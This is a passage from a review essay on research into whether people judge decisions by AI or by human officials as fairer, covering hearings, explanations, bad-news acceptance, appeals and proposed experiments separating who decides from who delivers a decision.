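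So people rated a machine that gave a hearing and an explanation about as fair as a human who gave neither, but when both followed the same procedure, they rated the human much fairer. How much this matters depends on what the claimant would otherwise get. If Ruth's alternative is an official who never speaks to her and cannot explain the result, a machine that does both would seem just as fair. If her alternative is an hour with an official who listens, the machine would seem clearly worse. Chen and colleagues point out that many human proceedings involve no hearing, and that hearings before a machine may be cheaper.

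### Accuracy, thoroughness and voice

Chen and colleagues also asked why the human judge scored higher on fairness. After the fairness question, participants rated how thoroughly the judge had considered the facts, how well the judge understood John's perspective, how often the judge was correct, and whether John felt he had a good chance to voice his arguments. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fairness gap each belief accounted for.

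The logic is easiest to see with accuracy. Let Y(t, m) be the fairness rating a person would give to decider t, where 0 is the human and 1 the AI, if she believed its accuracy to be m. Let M(t) be the accuracy she would actually expect from decider t. The whole effect of replacing the human with an AI is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), and it divides into two parts:

- the part that runs through accuracy, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), in which the decider is an AI throughout and only the belief about its accuracy changes;
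- the direct part, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), in which the belief stays fixed and only the decider changes.

By this method, accuracy accounted for 29.3 percent of the gap in the second study, thoroughness for 27.3 percent, understanding for 12.0 percent and voice for 2.0 percent, leaving about 29 percent unexplained. Chen and colleagues call accuracy and thoroughness "hard" factors and infer that the human advantage lies mostly in beliefs about the quality of the work, which could change.

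The analysis gives weak evidence about causes. Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), the rating from someone who reads about an AI but expects it to be exactly as accurate as she would expect a human to be. The researchers randomly assigned which judge each participant read about, but not what participants believed about that judge. The estimate therefore assumes that nothing else affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers adjusted for one obvious candidate, trust in legal authorities, but acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that no data can verify it.

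The analysis also shares a weakness with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's. Participants in both rated fairness first and may have adjusted their later answers to match. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's data, expected accuracy did not significantly explain the machine's disadvantage, and people in the crime and loan experiment slightly favoured the human even though the performance figures favoured neither. Beliefs about accuracy probably explain part of the gap, but the 29.3 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

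Voice does matter, as a hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points in the same study. It explains little of the gap because the story gave John the same hearing whoever decided, and because participants had to guess what John felt.

### From explaining models to explaining refusals

A hearing lets the claimant speak, and reasons are what she gets back. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested four ways that computer scientists had proposed to explain a model's output. Applied to Ruth, they would look like this:

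- Input influence: a list of the facts in her file, with how much each one raised or lowered her score.
- Sensitivity: how much each fact would have to change for her claim to succeed.
- Case-based: the past claimant whose file most resembles hers, and what happened to him.
- Demographic: the share of people of her age, sex or occupation whose claims succeeded.

In one study, nineteen people in a British city thought aloud about fictional refusals and penalties involving loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. One objected that the system ignored the actual ability of the man being judged. Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation", and a third found the computer rude. Several rejected using other people's records to judge an individual. Participants were more content when the explanation included something the affected person could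 do, such as asking for a smaller loan.

In one online experiment, 325 people each saw one style of explanation, or none, across twelve cases, and the style made almost no difference to how just they thought the decisions were. In another, 65 people compared all four styles for the same refused customer and fairly consistently rated the case-based explanation lowest. The larger experiment is the better guide to Ruth's reaction, because a real claimant usually gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. But it had only 65 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

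In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024; final version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2026) recruited 4,250 Germans, matched to the population by age, gender and education. They showed each participant three administrative decisions: an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate's application for a master's degree in psychology. The letter announcing a human decision was signed. The automated version was unsigned and stated that the decision was fully automated.

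Each participant saw one of five kinds of letter. In the daycare case, the barest letter only expressed regret that the authority could not offer a place. A second added that allocation follows the applicable regulations, which gives the mother no information about her case, and a third stated the general rule about capacity and distance from home. The last two applied that rule to her. One explained that the daycare centres she had named were full, and the other that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. The table shows how much each kind of reason added to the fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with no reason, and the size of the human-AI fairness gap for each. The figures cover all three decisions and adjust for participants' age, gender, education and whether they had children.

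| Reason in the letter | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Cause of the result | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Individualised reasons helped the machine more than the human and closed about two-thirds of the gap between them. The gap fell to less than a tenth of a point for university admission, and it was no longer statistically significant for refugees. In the daycare case, it remained significant at 0.26 to 0.36 points.

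In the German data, the human's lead shrank when both deciders gave the same individual reasons. This supports the view more strongly than the robot court results, where the human judge kept the whole lead when both judges followed the same procedure. Reasons also had a larger effect than who decided. An automated decision with a stated cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision with no reason, and about 0.3 points higher than a human decision that only recited the rule. Ruth would probably find a signed form letter less fair than an unsigned letter that discussed her spine.

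Two features of the experiment limit how widely its result applies. The fairness score averages ratings of the procedure and of the outcome, and some of the reasons given were good ones. A mother who learns that every centre on her list is full can see that neither a person nor a machine could have helped her. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that they chose decisions with clear criteria, and that contested or discretionary decisions may go differently. If a statistical model refused Ruth, its reason would be that people with files like hers have usually failed the legal test, which is close to the answer that offended Binns and colleagues' participants.

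The other limit is that the researchers wrote the reasons, so every reason was true. Even the empty phrase about regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues warn that offsetting has the same weakness, since an agency could hold long hearings that never change an outcome or give soothing explanations that are false.

### Machines that follow the law more closely than judges

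If beliefs about accuracy drive much of the gap, it should shrink as machines prove accurate, and Chen and colleagues think it could reverse where decisions have a checkable right answer. Whether machines are accurate enough is partly a separate question, and the evidence on it has changed quickly.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The defendant was a military commander who had supported troops who committed war crimes, and the legal question was whether his help had to be specifically directed at the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the precedent in the file pointed to upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and mocked the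 tribunal. His character had no legal bearing on the appeal.

The model followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, 60 percentage points more often than the judges. Three judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own rulings, which the model never did, though the judges had only an hour.

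Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), is based on a second experiment with judges, by Klerman and Spamann. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes such a case, in which the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. GPT reached the legally correct outcome in 100 percent of cases, and the judges did so in 52 percent.

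Posner and Saran doubt that the model in *Judge AI* was the better judge. It decided much as law students had in the same experiment, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. Judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce a bad result, and according to legal realism this is part of their job. This defence of the judges is weaker for the second experiment, where they departed from the law about half the time without favouring the more sympathetic party.

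Accuracy also has a clear meaning only where the law gives one answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breach every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 percent of the time. An agency that must decide whether Ruth's pain "substantially" limits her work would face the same problem, because its choice of model would partly determine the answer.

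### Why accuracy may not be enough

These tests of legal accuracy did not measure public opinion, which other evidence suggests follows performance only loosely. Participants in the robot court experiments read a bail story that described the algorithm and the human judge in the same words, as able to predict flight and reoffending "to a very high degree of accuracy", yet they expected the algorithm to make more mistakes. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies trusted a model less after watching it work, even though it beat the human. The gap also persisted in the experiments that Demir and colleagues and Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues published in 2026, although machines had improved enormously since the robot court data were collected, before the release of ChatGPT.

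Litigants also want more than a correct result. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists what a fair trial usually includes: the right to be heard and to present a case, impartial judges, timely notice and, in many systems, a way to challenge the judgment. The number of minutes each side had to speak does not show that the court heard them. In the 1990 workload experiment, students valued speaking even after the decision was final, when speaking could not make it more accurate.

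Better accuracy would also fail to resolve the complaint about percentages. If the agency's model rose from 80 to 95 percent correct, Ruth's score would still come from other people's claims, and the model would still have no field for her scan. Some of Binns and colleagues' participants took the opposite view, that fairness hardly applies to a machine that does what it is told, and one called accurate inferences "statistically fair". Better accuracy would presumably satisfy people who think this way, but the others object to the kind of judgement the machine makes.

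This reply weakens the prediction about accuracy more than the case for hearings and reasons. Beyond a correct result, litigants are supposed to want to be heard and to get an answer about their own case, and both raised the ratings of machines. However, neither set of experiments let the losing person appeal to a human, which *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* counts as an important safeguard. Martin and Waldman found that an appeal process made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate after a bad outcome, so a machine decision that comes with a hearing, reasons and an appeal to a human might be rated higher than any in these studies.

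## The view that people take bad news better from a machine

The arguments for human review and for better reasons are both based on the assumption that people initially trust a machine's decision less than a human's and need something to make up for it. In some experiments, people who had just lost trusted the machine's decision more. If the same is true of Ruth, an official's signature could make the refusal harder for her to accept by giving her someone to suspect.

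### Losing to a manager or to a system

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me*, ran six experiments, mostly about disputes and discipline at work, with 2,794 people in the final samples. In the first, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined that they were interns who had quarrelled with another intern over the credit for a project. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data decided the dispute. Participants either won the credit and a job offer or got neither, then rated from 1 to 7 how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was.

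The losers rated the AI 0.72 points higher than the manager. The winners rated the manager 0.23 points higher than the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. When 421 Americans read a similar story about a bonus, the losers rated the AI 0.53 points higher and the winners rated the manager 0.31 points higher, though the winners' difference was again not significant.

Winning or losing mattered far more than who decided. Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points among the students and 2.35 among the Americans. It lowered the AI's rating by only 0.89 and 1.51 points.

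Choi and Chao conclude that good news seems equally fair from either source, but this half of their finding is less secure. Both groups of winners leaned towards the manager, and a precision-weighted average of the two results puts the manager ahead by about 0.28 points, which narrowly misses significance. An earlier conference poster by the same researchers, *Fairness Vs. Sociability* (Choi and Chao, 2021), reported that people reacted worse to good news from an AI because it seemed less sociable. An agency that automates its letters might therefore lose a little goodwill among the claimants it pays.

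Choi and Chao ran two further experiments with a harsher story, first with 248 Americans and then with 638 people, mostly Europeans and Africans. Participants imagined that they had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. A manager or an AI then let them off, suspended them for three months or fired them. Both times the AI seemed fairer than the manager, and its decision more acceptable as a result, only when it fired them. It had no advantage when it suspended them, though most people would consider that bad news too.

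In one experiment, the bad news had a small but real consequence. An AI or a research assistant supposedly judged how well 218 students had clicked on dots on a screen. Whatever their score, the students were told that it was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more practice rounds. Those who thought an AI had judged them rated the decider as fairer, and higher fairness ratings went with better scores in the final round. Choi and Chao take this to mean that feeling fairly treated made the students try harder. But the students rated the decider after the final round, so doing well may have put them in a more generous mood.

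The evidence on acceptance is weaker than the evidence on fairness. Choi and Chao asked participants how acceptable the decision was, but they mainly report the decider's effect on acceptance through fairness ratings. That estimate could be biased by other factors that influence both fairness ratings and acceptance. The researchers also dropped 353 of their 3,147 recruits, including more than a quarter of those in the first experiment, for failing to follow instructions or misremembering the story. Because these people had already read their version of the story, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the decider.

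### A reminder that AI can copy human bias

In the last experiment, all 1,092 participants lost a bonus. A manager made the decision for some and an AI for others, both following the same company policies. A third group got the AI's decision and also read that such systems learn from past managers' decisions and can copy their biases. People rated the AI as fairer than the manager, but the difference was no longer significant among those who had read about the biases. Choi and Chao take this as a sign that the AI's reputation for fairness is easy to correct.

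The reminder seems to have removed a little under half of the AI's lead over the manager. The regression compares each group with the average of all three. Its coefficients are 0.14 for the AI and 0.01 for the AI with the reminder, which places the manager 0.15 below the average. The AI therefore led the manager by about 0.29 points without the reminder and by about 0.16 with it. With roughly 360 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably distinguish the reminded group from either of the others.

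The lead of 0.29 points is also smaller than the AI's 0.53-point lead in the earlier bonus story, where the AI had ten years of data and the manager had ten years of experience. Some of that earlier lead may have come from the AI's ten years of data, although the two samples also came from different countries.

### Why a slight needs someone who meant it

One explanation is that people resent a bad outcome more when they think somebody intended it. The classic evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

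Suppose Ana proposes to keep $8 of $10 and give Ben $2. If Ben refuses, they both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept, yet people often refuse offers of less than about a fifth of the total. Say Ana's greed insults Ben, and the insult feels as bad to him as losing $3. Accepting then leaves him at 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the zero he gets by refusing. Now suppose a computer picks the same split at random. Ana didn't choose it, so Ben isn't insulted. Accepting is worth the full $2 to him, and he takes it.

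Blount (1995) found in *When social outcomes aren't fair* that people accepted unequal splits more often when a computer had drawn them at random. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a later ultimatum experiment with the same result. Other researchers found that skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, rose in response to unfair offers from a human but not from a computer.

Good intentions seem to work the same way. In experiments that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite, people were more likely to return a favour that a person had chosen to do. This would explain why Choi and Chao's winners leaned slightly towards the manager.

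Two other results support the idea that people excuse machines because they see no motive in them. In the dot-clicking experiment, students rated the AI as more objective and less emotional than the research assistant, but only the lack of emotion helped explain why they thought it fairer. In three experiments on financial decisions, Miazek and Bocian (2025, *When AI is fairer than humans*) found that people tend to call a decision fair when it benefits them. This tendency was weaker when an AI decided, which Miazek and Bocian attribute to people liking the AI less and seeing less of a mind in it.

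People don't always take bad news better from a machine. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* describes a version of the game with a third player who receives a share but has no say. Responders accepted 53 percent of the offers from a computer and 52 percent of those from people. When the offer was unfair only to the responder, the typical responder accepted 29 percent from the computer and 33 percent from people. Responders accepted clearly more offers from the computer only when the offer was fair to them and unfair to the third player, at 67 percent against 52, and even then they varied greatly.

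A random draw is also a poor comparison for the software that refused Ruth. The draw gives both players an equal chance of the larger share, so people may accept the result because the draw was fair and not because nobody intended it. The software assessed Ruth, and people at the agency chose it and set the cut-off at 50 percent. She will be less angry with a machine than with an official only if she doesn't think about who set it up.

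### Preferring an impartial decider

Machines may also benefit from being seen as impartial. In a set of online experiments, researchers asked 119 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a human resources manager decides and one where an AI does. On a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.18. Yet 77 percent chose the manager when asked who should decide about them. They thought a human gave them a better chance, and one explained that charm would not work on a machine.

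The researchers then described the human official as biased and asked 369 people to choose a decider for hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. When the official favoured people like the participant, 63 percent chose the official. When the official was biased against people like the participant, only 19 percent did. When participants did not know which way the bias would go, 63 percent chose the AI. The researchers had told participants that the AI had no such bias, and no one can guarantee that about real software. Still, the results suggest that people most want an impartial decider when they expect bias to hurt them, and someone who has just received an unfavourable decision has some reason to suspect that it did.

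People may prefer that a machine make a decision and still dislike what it decides. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), pairs of participants earned money in three tasks, and a third party then redistributed the total between them. More than 63 percent chose an algorithm over a human as the third party. Chugunova and Luhan expected the algorithm to appeal mainly where a human might discriminate, so in some versions they revealed which group each person belonged to. The preference was about as strong in those versions as in the others.

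Once participants saw the results, they rated the algorithm's decisions as fair as the human's but were slightly less satisfied with them. This may be partly because the algorithm was crude. It more often produced splits that didn't follow a recognisable principle such as equal shares or reward for merit. Participants reacted most strongly against those splits, and tolerated ones based on a principle they did not share much more easily. The result carries more weight because participants' own money was at stake.

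Chugunova and Luhan also describe a field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Workers received their lists of items to collect from either a computer terminal or a human manager. Those who used the terminal thought the lists were fairer and worked almost 20 percent more efficiently. A list of items to collect doesn't judge anyone's character or needs, but the experiment did involve real workers doing their jobs.

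### The same assessment under two labels

Other experiments that change only the label on a decision find the opposite. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed people a series of loan applicants, with an assessment of whether each would repay and the actual outcome. Half the participants believed a human analyst had made the assessments, and half believed a statistical model had. Both groups saw the same assessments, which in some versions were biased against women.

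Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret than the analyst. The gap appeared as soon as they saw one mistake, and bias widened it. They judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model. This resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that seeing a model err puts people off it. It also suggests one reason the results conflict with those of Choi and Chao, whose losing participants never learned whether the decision was wrong. In another pair of experiments, people punished an AI more than a human expert for inconsistent performance, but were more tolerant of the AI when they thought it had little control over a bad outcome.

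Visible mistakes cannot explain every result in favour of humans. Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence*, asked 250 Chinese pupils, averaging 13 years old, to imagine getting back marked mathematics homework. The pupils thought the marking fairer, and accepted it more readily, when their teacher had done it than when an AI had. An explanation for the lost marks widened the gap, whereas in Henning and Langenbach's German letters individual reasons narrowed it. The pupils' results are fragile because Zhang and colleagues gave each of the four versions to a single class, so a difference between versions could just be a difference between classes. Still, the gap suggests that losing something oneself does not always make a machine seem fairer.

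### Why the courtroom results go the other way

The experiments differ in several respects at once, including who gave the ratings and what they knew.

| Study | Decision | Who gave the ratings | What they knew | Seemed fairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Chao | Bonus, credit, dismissal | People imagining their own case | They had lost | AI |
| Chen and colleagues | Refund, bail, sentence | Onlookers | Another person had lost | Human |
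| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Policing, school places, refugees | Onlookers | No outcome | Human, slightly |
| Mok and colleagues | Loan risk | Onlookers | Which assessments proved wrong | Human |
| Zhang and colleagues | Homework marks | Pupils imagining their own case | They had lost marks | Human |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Sharing of earnings | People with their own money at stake | Their new share | Neither |

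Whether people knew the outcome does not explain why the studies disagree. John Smith lost in every robot court story, and people still rated the human judge as fairer. Choi and Chao's participants lost something themselves, which probably matters, since an onlooker has no hurt pride and no reason to wonder whether the judge disliked him. But the pupils also lost something, and they preferred the teacher.

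The stakes of a decision also don't reliably predict whether people will take bad news better from a machine. In the accident story, the AI had an advantage when it fired people but not when it suspended them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study in which people thought algorithms were fairer than humans for severe decisions, such as whether to bring criminal charges. The first robot court study was too small to show whether the human's lead depended on the stakes.

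The kind of human involved is a more promising explanation. A judge has no interest in the case and is bound by legal safeguards against bias. Pupils know their teacher and often trust her. A human resources manager works for the company, and an employee may easily suspect her of having favourites. If this explanation is right, people respond best to a machine when they already have reason to distrust the human alternative, as with the Black participants who preferred red-light cameras to a police officer. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments on biased officials varied how suspicious the human looked but measured which decider people chose in advance, not how they took a loss.

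Choi and Chao offer a different explanation for a related conflict. In earlier research, applicants preferred a human decider when an organisation accepted them and had no preference when it rejected them. Choi and Chao argue that applicants stand to gain something new, whereas their own participants already belonged to a company and stood to lose standing or pay. Who decided would then matter most to applicants after a good decision and to employees after a bad one. The distinction is hard to apply, because a refused bonus is as much a missed gain as a loss. If it holds, Ruth, who was claiming a benefit for the first time, is more like a rejected applicant, and it would hardly matter to her who refused her. Someone whose existing benefit the agency stopped would be closer to the fired employee.

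The deciders in Choi and Chao's experiments also worked entirely from files. Choi and Chao suggest that a lack of emotion might count against a machine in settings such as mediation, where the decider has to talk to people and respond to their feelings. The machine's lack of emotion may seem even-handed if the agency decides Ruth's disability claim on documents alone, but indifferent if she gets a hearing about her pain.

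None of the six experiments tested a machine's decision that a human signs or announces. Choi and Chao leave open whether a human who takes an AI's advice would add a welcome human touch or make the decision seem less impartial. The claim that human delivery lowers acceptance therefore rests on comparisons between a human alone and a machine alone. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues did test hybrid courts and found little sign of harm among onlookers.

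### Fewer appeals as a harm

Choi and Chao do not recommend using machines to keep people quiet, and in an article for managers they warn that "the primary risk is not rebellion, but resignation". They advise employers to accompany automated decisions with clear explanations, a way to appeal and human review, and to track appeals, complaints and departures. They also write that people are far less inclined to appeal a negative decision by an AI. The six experiments did not test this, since they measured ratings and effort and gave nobody a chance to appeal. It is a reasonable guess, because people who think a decision is fair have less reason to fight it.

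The harm from fewer appeals depends on who stops appealing. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If 30 percent of those 200 people appeal after a letter from an official, and all of them win, the agency corrects 60 mistakes. If only 20 percent appeal after a letter from a machine, it corrects 40. Twenty more people go without money they are entitled to, while the agency's complaint figures improve. Fewer appeals by people whose refusals were correct would do no such harm and would spare them months of false hope. But people who give up because they don't feel slighted are not especially likely to have weak cases, since whether Ruth feels slighted has nothing to do with whether she meets the legal test.

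According to an article published by Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, outrage and blame are essential for spotting injustice and holding wrongdoers to account. Choi and Chao cite experiments in which people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. But Mok and colleagues' participants judged a biased model more harshly than an equally biased analyst. Both findings can be true, because people can think a decision is unfair and still have nobody to be angry with. If people appeal only when they are angry, machine decisions could get poor fairness ratings but few appeals.

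The agency would also learn less about its model if fewer people appealed. The model has no field for Ruth's scan, and nobody at the agency will find that out if she does not appeal and no official rings her surgeon.

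## Whether it matters who tells or who decides

In Choi and Chao's experiments, participants who lost a bonus learned that a manager or an AI had decided against them, and nobody else delivered the news. The Hong Kong university HKUST (2026) nonetheless presents the research under the heading "Bad News Seems Fairer When It Comes From AI", which sounds like a finding about who delivers the news.

Most research in this field doesn't separate the effect of who tells from the effect of who decides. Henning and Langenbach's German letters were signed only when a human had decided, so any difference in how people responded combines the effects of the signature and the human decision. In Chen and colleagues' robot court, the same system heard John Smith and ruled against him. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven consumer studies that compared algorithmic with human deciders. *Fairness Perceptions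 of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, also mainly compares human with algorithmic decisions, and it covers some hybrids.

These experiments don't show whether Ruth's agency should pay a caseworker to call her with a result he cannot change. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came close to testing this, because people in their study still dealt with an official when the machine decided alone, but the study had no version without the official for comparison.

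### Crossing the decider with the teller

A suitable experiment would vary the two roles independently, which gives four versions of Ruth's refusal.

| | A human tells Ruth | A machine tells Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| **A human decides** | An official refuses the claim and rings her | An official refuses the claim, and an automated voice rings her |
| **A machine decides** | The software refuses the claim, and a caseworker rings her | The software refuses the claim, and an automated voice rings her |

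Everything else has to stay the same, including the reasons, the wording and the right to appeal. The caseworker's call is compared with an automated voice rather than a printed letter because a difference between a call and a letter could be due to the medium. Ruth must also know who decided. If she assumes that the caseworker on the telephone refused her claim, she is effectively in the version where a human decides, so the researchers should ask participants afterwards who they thought made the decision.

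The table below uses invented fairness ratings of a refusal, from 1 to 7, to illustrate what each view predicts. The view that human involvement restores fairness has two rows because the human in the hybrid experiments always had some say over the outcome. People may have valued dealing with a person, or having somebody who could have said yes.

| View (invented ratings) | Human decides, human tells | Human decides, machine tells | Machine decides, human tells | Machine decides, machine tells |
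|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human's presence restores fairness | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| A human's authority restores fairness | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Reasons and hearings matter more | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| People take bad news better from a machine | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

An ordinary experiment, which compares a human who does everything with a machine that does everything, would find the same gap of 0.5 points whether people want a human's presence or a human's authority. The two explanations predict different results only in the middle columns. A caseworker who merely conveys the machine's refusal adds 0.4 points if people want presence, and 0.1 if they want authority.

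The row for reasons and hearings assumes that Ruth gets the same individual reasons in all four versions. Its gap of 0.2 points between deciders is about what Henning and Langenbach found in that situation. Because the reasons are the same throughout, the table can't show the effect of giving them, which is the view's main prediction. In the German letters, stating the cause of a refusal raised ratings by at least twice the 0.4 points that a messenger adds in the most favourable row.

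The last row depends on people resenting a bad outcome more when they think somebody intended it. Ruth has little reason to resent a caseworker who had no say, so the agency loses only 0.1 points from his call. It would lose more if she suspected him of using the computer as an excuse.

### How many people it would take

Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the researchers use the usual 5 percent test, and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of people in each cell is then

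n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / d²,

where d is the difference they hope to detect, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Everything above the line comes to about 35.3. A difference of 0.4 points therefore needs about 220 people per cell, and a difference of 0.2 needs about 880. For all four cells, that means roughly 880 people or 3,500.

Confirming a messenger effect of 0.1 points would take about 3,500 people per cell, more than most researchers could afford to recruit. Ruling out a large effect takes fewer people. With 880 per cell, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 0.14 points, so a researcher who measured a difference of 0.1 could confidently reject the 0.4 predicted by the presence explanation.

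Two complications raise the required sample sizes. A kind voice may help only when a machine decided, since a human decision already has a person behind it. Testing that means comparing two differences, which takes twice as many people per cell, about 440 to detect a gap of 0.4 points. Readers may also mix up who told them the decision. If a fifth of each cell did so, about the share who misremembered the hearing in the robot court experiments, a true difference of 0.4 would appear as 0.24, because four-fifths of the readers would react to the right version and one-fifth to the opposite one. The simple comparison of who told them would then need about 610 people per cell.

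### Being treated well while hearing bad news

The best theoretical reason to expect a messenger to help is interactional justice, which Demir and colleagues measured as interactional fairness. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, who developed the idea in 1986, included respect, dignity, and truthful explanations that justify the outcome. A caseworker without authority can be respectful and truthful, but can justify a refusal only as well as the model's decision can be explained.

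The classic field evidence comes from a 1990 study by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg of manufacturing plants that had temporarily cut wages by 15 percent. Employee theft rose, but it rose less where managers had explained the same cut thoroughly and sensitively. The way managers delivered the news affected what employees did as well as what they said. However, people delivered it in both cases, so the study shows that a good explanation works better than a poor one, but it does not show whether the explainer has to be human.

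Recent work with AI deciders measures interactional justice in an odd way. In one survey experiment, 446 North American workers read that a manager or an algorithm had analysed their data and decided on matters such as a promotion, a training course or a dismissal. They rated whether the decider had treated them with dignity, although the stories described no conversation. Managers generally scored higher, but a favourable decision from an algorithm sometimes scored higher than an unfavourable one from a manager. If workers felt they were treated with less dignity merely because an algorithm had assessed them, a polite caseworker who delivered the decision would come too late to prevent that.

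*The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, 2026) describes a study in which people who thought a judge was empathetic trusted that judge more, and people with more trust were more willing to accept the judgment. This held for both human and AI judges, but people saw the human judge as much more empathetic.

A machine's manner can improve, though. In another study they review, evaluators who were not expert mediators compared a language model's messages to people in a dispute with messages from human mediators. They rated the model's messages as equal or better in 84 percent of cases, on a checklist that included neutrality and awareness of feelings. A set of workplace experiments found that people accepted an algorithm's decisions less readily than a human's, but giving the algorithm human-like features reversed the preference. The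 algorithm still made the decisions, and only the way it appeared to people changed.

So the human caller's advantage may depend less on tone than it once did. If an automated voice can apologise as gracefully as a caseworker, any remaining advantage must come from Ruth knowing that a person is sorry.

### Software that talks while people decide

A mediator talks with the parties and suggests terms, but the parties decide, so replacing a human mediator with software changes only who talks. Replacing a human arbitrator, who hears the parties and then rules, also changes who decides. *Can computers be fair?* (Sela, 2018) compared software with humans in online mediation and online arbitration, and measured the disputants' sense of procedural justice. If software did worse in arbitration but not in mediation, the likely cause would be its power to decide. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite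 Sela's work for the point that people's preference between humans and machines depends partly on who controls the outcome.

*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2025) comes closest to separately varying who tells and who decides. In a web experiment with 1,000 participants, Park studied a chatbot as mediator and an AI as author of the settlement proposal in court-attached mediation. Participants were sceptical of AI mediation at first, but much less so after going through the process and reading the proposal. They often judged the AI's plans fairer and more accurate than human plans. Neither the chatbot nor the AI's authorship significantly affected their willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the mediation.

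If Park divided the participants evenly, about 500 had a chatbot and 500 did not, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.18 standard deviations most of the time. A large effect of who talks is therefore unlikely in this setting. But the participants could reject the plan, so they had less need of a sympathetic listener than Ruth has.

Explanations also worked differently in Park's experiment than in the German letters. General explanations increased acceptance when a chatbot ran the mediation, but case-specific explanations backfired when a human had written the proposal. Perhaps people want to know how an unfamiliar process works, but take a human's detailed case for a settlement as pressure to sign.

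Job interviews have more at stake. In a large field experiment, researchers randomly assigned real applicants for customer service jobs with 43 client companies to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. According to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, people preferred talking to the machine. This is good evidence that real applicants will accept being interviewed by software when a person decides. However, it doesn't show how they would take a rejection from software, and somebody hoping for a job may be more tolerant than somebody who has just lost an income.

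Few studies vary both who makes a decision and who delivers it, and Park's took place in a setting where nobody imposes a decision. An agency that cites the hybrid experiments to defend its use of messengers is extrapolating from people who could change the outcome to messengers who cannot.

### Which qualities of the decider go with fairness

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence about what a messenger lacks. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who let out property to holidaymakers. They then gave 223 participants a scenario, based on an algorithm proposed in Amsterdam, in which a city looks for illegal holiday lets. Either an AI system decided alone, or a human decided with its help. The scenario also varied whether the model followed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether the public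 could see its data.

Participants rated the decider's ability, benevolence (meaning well towards the person) and integrity, three qualities from a standard model of trustworthiness. A human and AI together scored better than the AI alone on all three, though the integrity result came from an exploratory analysis. The type of model and the source of the data had no detectable effect of their own on perceived integrity. Higher ratings of ability and integrity went with higher fairness ratings, and appeared to explain the human's effect on fairness. Benevolence was not linked to fairness in this way.

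That is a problem for the messenger, because a caseworker on the telephone can most easily show benevolence and cannot show ability through a decision he did not make. The finding also fits two earlier experiments that Yurrita and colleagues review, in which a human only supervised the algorithm's decisions and people rated the arrangement no differently from full automation.

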